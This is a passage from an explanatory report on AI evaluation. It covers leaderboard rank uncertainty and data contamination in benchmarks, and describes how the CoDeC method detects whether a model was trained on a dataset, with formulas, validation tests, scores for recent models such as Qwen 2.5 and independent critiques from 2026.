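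The leaderboard also shows more of the uncertainty than it used to. Next to each model's rank, Arena gives a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given all the models' margins of error. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap, so a pair as close as the two GPT-4 versions in *Elo Uncovered* would normally count as tied.

Companies may still test several private versions of a model before release. Under its policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels a score based on pre-release votes "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. If all 1,000 came from matches against one equally strong opponent, the margin of error on the rating gap between the two would still be about 20 points either way.

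## Checking whether a model was trained on the test data

A leaderboard built on human votes receives new prompts every day, but most other tests of language models are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Many benchmarks are on the public internet, where developers also collect training text, so test questions, or text much like them, can end up in a model's training data. This is called data contamination. It makes a score misleading because the model may be repeating answers from training and could do much worse on new questions of the same kind.

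In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Its reasons, given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), were that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, and that many of the automatic checks rejected correct code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

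Developers can search their training data for copies of test questions, although a simple search misses paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't see the data, so they look for signs in the model's behaviour. Many methods are meant to detect whether a single text was in the training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a review of 50 papers, tested three assumptions behind such methods and found that detection based on them can be little better than guessing. CoDeC, which Boubdir helped to develop at NVIDIA, instead gives one score for a whole dataset.

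### How CoDeC works

CoDeC relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. An example from an unfamiliar dataset should help the model predict the next item, while one from a familiar dataset should help less or even make the prediction worse.

1. Give the model one item from the dataset and record its confidence, the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the item's tokens. The model doesn't write anything.
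2. Put another item, chosen at random from the same dataset, in front of the first and measure the first item's tokens again.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second.
4. Repeat for the other items and report the share on which confidence fell.

If L(x) is the confidence in item x alone and L(x | c) is the confidence after the added item c, then

Δ(x) = L(x | c) − L(x)

S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

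N is the number of items, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Zawalski and colleagues leave out each item's first ten tokens, where the change from one text to another could distort the result. They also average Δ over five random choices of c.

If an item's confidence rises from −2.1 alone to −1.8 with context, the item adds nothing to the score. A drop from −1.20 to −1.25 would count in full, because only the direction of the change matters.

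If confidence decreases for 83 of 100 items, the score is 83%. Treating each item as an independent trial gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 7 points. With 1,000 items, the margin would be about 2 points.

### Why confidence falls on familiar text

Zawalski and colleagues illustrate the effect with Pythia 1.4B, a small model whose training data is public. That data included physics papers but not GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When they put a GSM8K problem about tickets to a ball game before one about the number of pupils in a class, the model's confidence rose on most tokens of the second, although the two shared little except their format. When they put a physics abstract about a trapped ion before one about trapping atoms, its confidence fell on nearly every token of the second.

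They give several reasons. A model trained on a dataset already reflects its style, vocabulary and format, so another example from it adds little. The example may also disrupt memorised sequences of words by triggering competing ones. Finally, they found that adding examples changes confidence in much the same way as a little further training. If a model has fitted a text very closely, almost any change makes its predictions of that text worse, whereas its predictions of unseen text can still improve.

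A score near 100% requires the added example to lower the model's confidence consistently, even if only by a tiny amount each time. Having little left to learn therefore can't explain a high score by itself. If the added example made no difference, confidence would rise about as often as it fell, and the score would be near 50%, as it is for an untrained model. An experiment with a smaller Pythia model fits this explanation. After further training on GSM8K, the model relied heavily on a few words of the current problem, and the added problem had only a slight influence.

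### Tests on models with known training data

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data they could check. For each model, they chose datasets from its training data, such as parts of Wikipedia and GitHub, and others that appeared too late to be included. The unseen datasets included recent benchmarks, newly released e-books and a log from an internal chat channel.

They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

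| Method | What it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | Effect of an added example on confidence | 99.9% |
| Zlib ratio | Confidence, adjusted for how far the text can be compressed | 89.6% |
| Min-K% | Confidence in the least probable tokens | 78.5% |
| Vanilla loss | Average confidence | 75.7% |

High confidence alone is a poor sign of contamination because a model is also confident about easy text. CoDeC avoids much of this problem by measuring the model's confidence in the same text twice and comparing the results.

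However, the seen datasets in this comparison came from large training collections, while the unseen ones were mostly benchmarks and private documents, so the two groups differed in the type of data as well as in whether the models had seen it. Zawalski and colleagues addressed this weakness more directly by fine-tuning four models on individual datasets, including some the models had never seen. The scores rose above 90% in every case.

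They also followed OLMo 7B through training, using copies that its developers had saved along the way and published. Scores for all datasets began near 50%. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the scores for training datasets rose sharply, while those for unseen datasets settled near their final values. The full run had 477,000 steps, so the gap appeared within about the first 2% of training.

At that point, the model had processed only a small part of its training data, probably not including most of the items in the test sample. CoDeC must therefore respond to familiarity with a kind of text, whether or not the exact items were in the training data.

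After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, a model also scored high on MMLU questions left out of the training. Training on paraphrased questions raised the score on the originals too. Zawalski and colleagues count this as contamination, since training on near-copies can also inflate a test result. A high score therefore does not prove that the test itself was in the training data.

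### Reading a score

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, either because they resemble the training data or because their items have little in common. In one experiment, four unrelated sources each scored below 20%, but a mixture of them scored around 50%.

The paper calls scores between 60% and 80% ambiguous. On their website, Zawalski and colleagues now start the ambiguous range at 40%, so a score of 50% is no longer reassuring by itself. They recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, including an older one that can't have been trained on it.

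These few scores from their running table show why this helps. They are for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of very hard academic questions), LiveCodeBench v5 (programming problems) and AIME 2024 (a US maths competition).

| Model | HLE | LiveCodeBench v5 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 88% | 87% | 21% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 87% | 81% | 27% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 58% | 42% | 86% |
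| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 68% | 25% | 60% |

Qwen 2.5 came out in September 2024 and HLE in January 2025, so Qwen's 68% can't come from training on the published test. A model can evidently score high on HLE without a leak, which makes Llama 4 Scout's 88% less alarming. Scout's 87% on LiveCodeBench is more suspicious because Qwen scored only 25% there. Phi's 86% on AIME also stands out, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the margin of error is about 12 points.

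Even a correct warning that a model was trained on test data doesn't show how much its accuracy is inflated. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, several models had high CoDeC scores for the problems but low scores for the solutions. These models may have been trained on the problems, or similar ones, without memorising how to solve them.

### Results on recent models

Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models. Most CoDeC scores on popular benchmarks were below 80%, and they concluded that developers had probably not trained these models directly on the tests. A few models stood out on particular benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HellaSwag, which tests whether it can choose the right ending for a short description.

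Their clearest case is Qwen 2.5. Its developers had reported deliberately training on GSM8K's training questions while removing those that overlapped heavily with the test questions. One small version scored 100% on the training questions and 27% on the test questions, which fits that account. The base models show the same gap, but the largest one scores much lower on the training questions.

| Qwen 2.5 base model | GSM8K training questions | GSM8K test questions |
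|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 99% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 68% | 20% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 16% |
| 72 billion | 45% | 11% |

Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better and depend less on memorised patterns. They may be right, but if all four models had the same training data, the largest scored only 45% on questions it was trained on. A low score for a large model is therefore weak evidence that its developer kept a benchmark out of the training data. The 253-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored below 20% on every benchmark, which is weak evidence for the same reason.

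### Running the test

NeMo Evaluator has ready-made CoDeC checks for 27 datasets, including the training and test parts of some benchmarks, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *codec*. By default, the software samples up to 1,000 items and draws five contexts for each.

Like the method in *Which Prompts*, CoDeC needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Even when they are available, the results may be meaningless. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its heavy training for chat and reasoning made it predict that the text would stop and a dialogue would begin. Labels such as "Question:" can also lower the score if they weren't in the training data, so Zawalski and colleagues advise testing only the text of the questions.

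An auditor can check a closed model by trying to make it recite the test. In its SWE-bench audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models over 15 turns and compared their replies with the real tasks and solutions. An exact recitation is stronger evidence than a CoDeC score that a model was trained on a particular question, but a model that fails to recite a question may still have been trained on it.

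### Independent tests in 2026

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models. They reproduced the main finding that training collections score higher than unseen benchmarks, but CoDeC was much less successful at deciding whether a model had been trained on one part of a dataset. Their tables add up to 71 correct verdicts out of 144 for CoDeC, counting scores between 60 and 80% as failures, and 105 out of 144 for LLM Dataset Inference, which compares the suspect data with similar data known to be unseen.

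In one test, Zawalski and colleagues took four sources from Pythia's training collection and compared the text used for training with text held back from it. Across four model sizes, all 32 scores were above 80%, so CoDeC wrongly flagged every held-back portion as training data. Under their broad definition these are not really errors, because the held-back text is so similar to the rest. An auditor still needs to tell the two apart, because a developer may legitimately train on a benchmark's practice questions but not its test questions, and a high score on the test questions could then look like evidence of cheating.

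The results for OLMo 2 are harder to explain this way. Its developers had trained it on GSM8K's training questions, but the 7-billion-parameter version scored below 60% on those and above 80% on the test questions. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to look for outliers among models compared on the same dataset, but not to certify that a benchmark is clean. LLM Dataset Inference wrongly flagged MMLU and another benchmark, possibly because their training and test questions differed in style or difficulty.

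Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, consider what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. They estimate the smallest share of leaked questions that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, as

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of questions tested, and e is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean questions, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. If confidence falls on 20% of clean questions and 95% of leaked ones, e is about 1.9, and a test of 100 questions could detect a leak of about 13%, provided the auditor already knows how clean questions score. If leaked and clean questions from the same benchmark score alike, as in the Pythia test, e is close to zero and no number of questions is enough. The formula is only a rough guide, since the sample sizes it gave were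 unreliable in all nine of the better-matched tests that Shihab and colleagues ran.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five types of contamination and argues that keeping a test set private addresses only one. Some contamination arises during a test run, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released, and whoever publishes the score is best placed to disclose it. None of the documents examined for the study covered all five.
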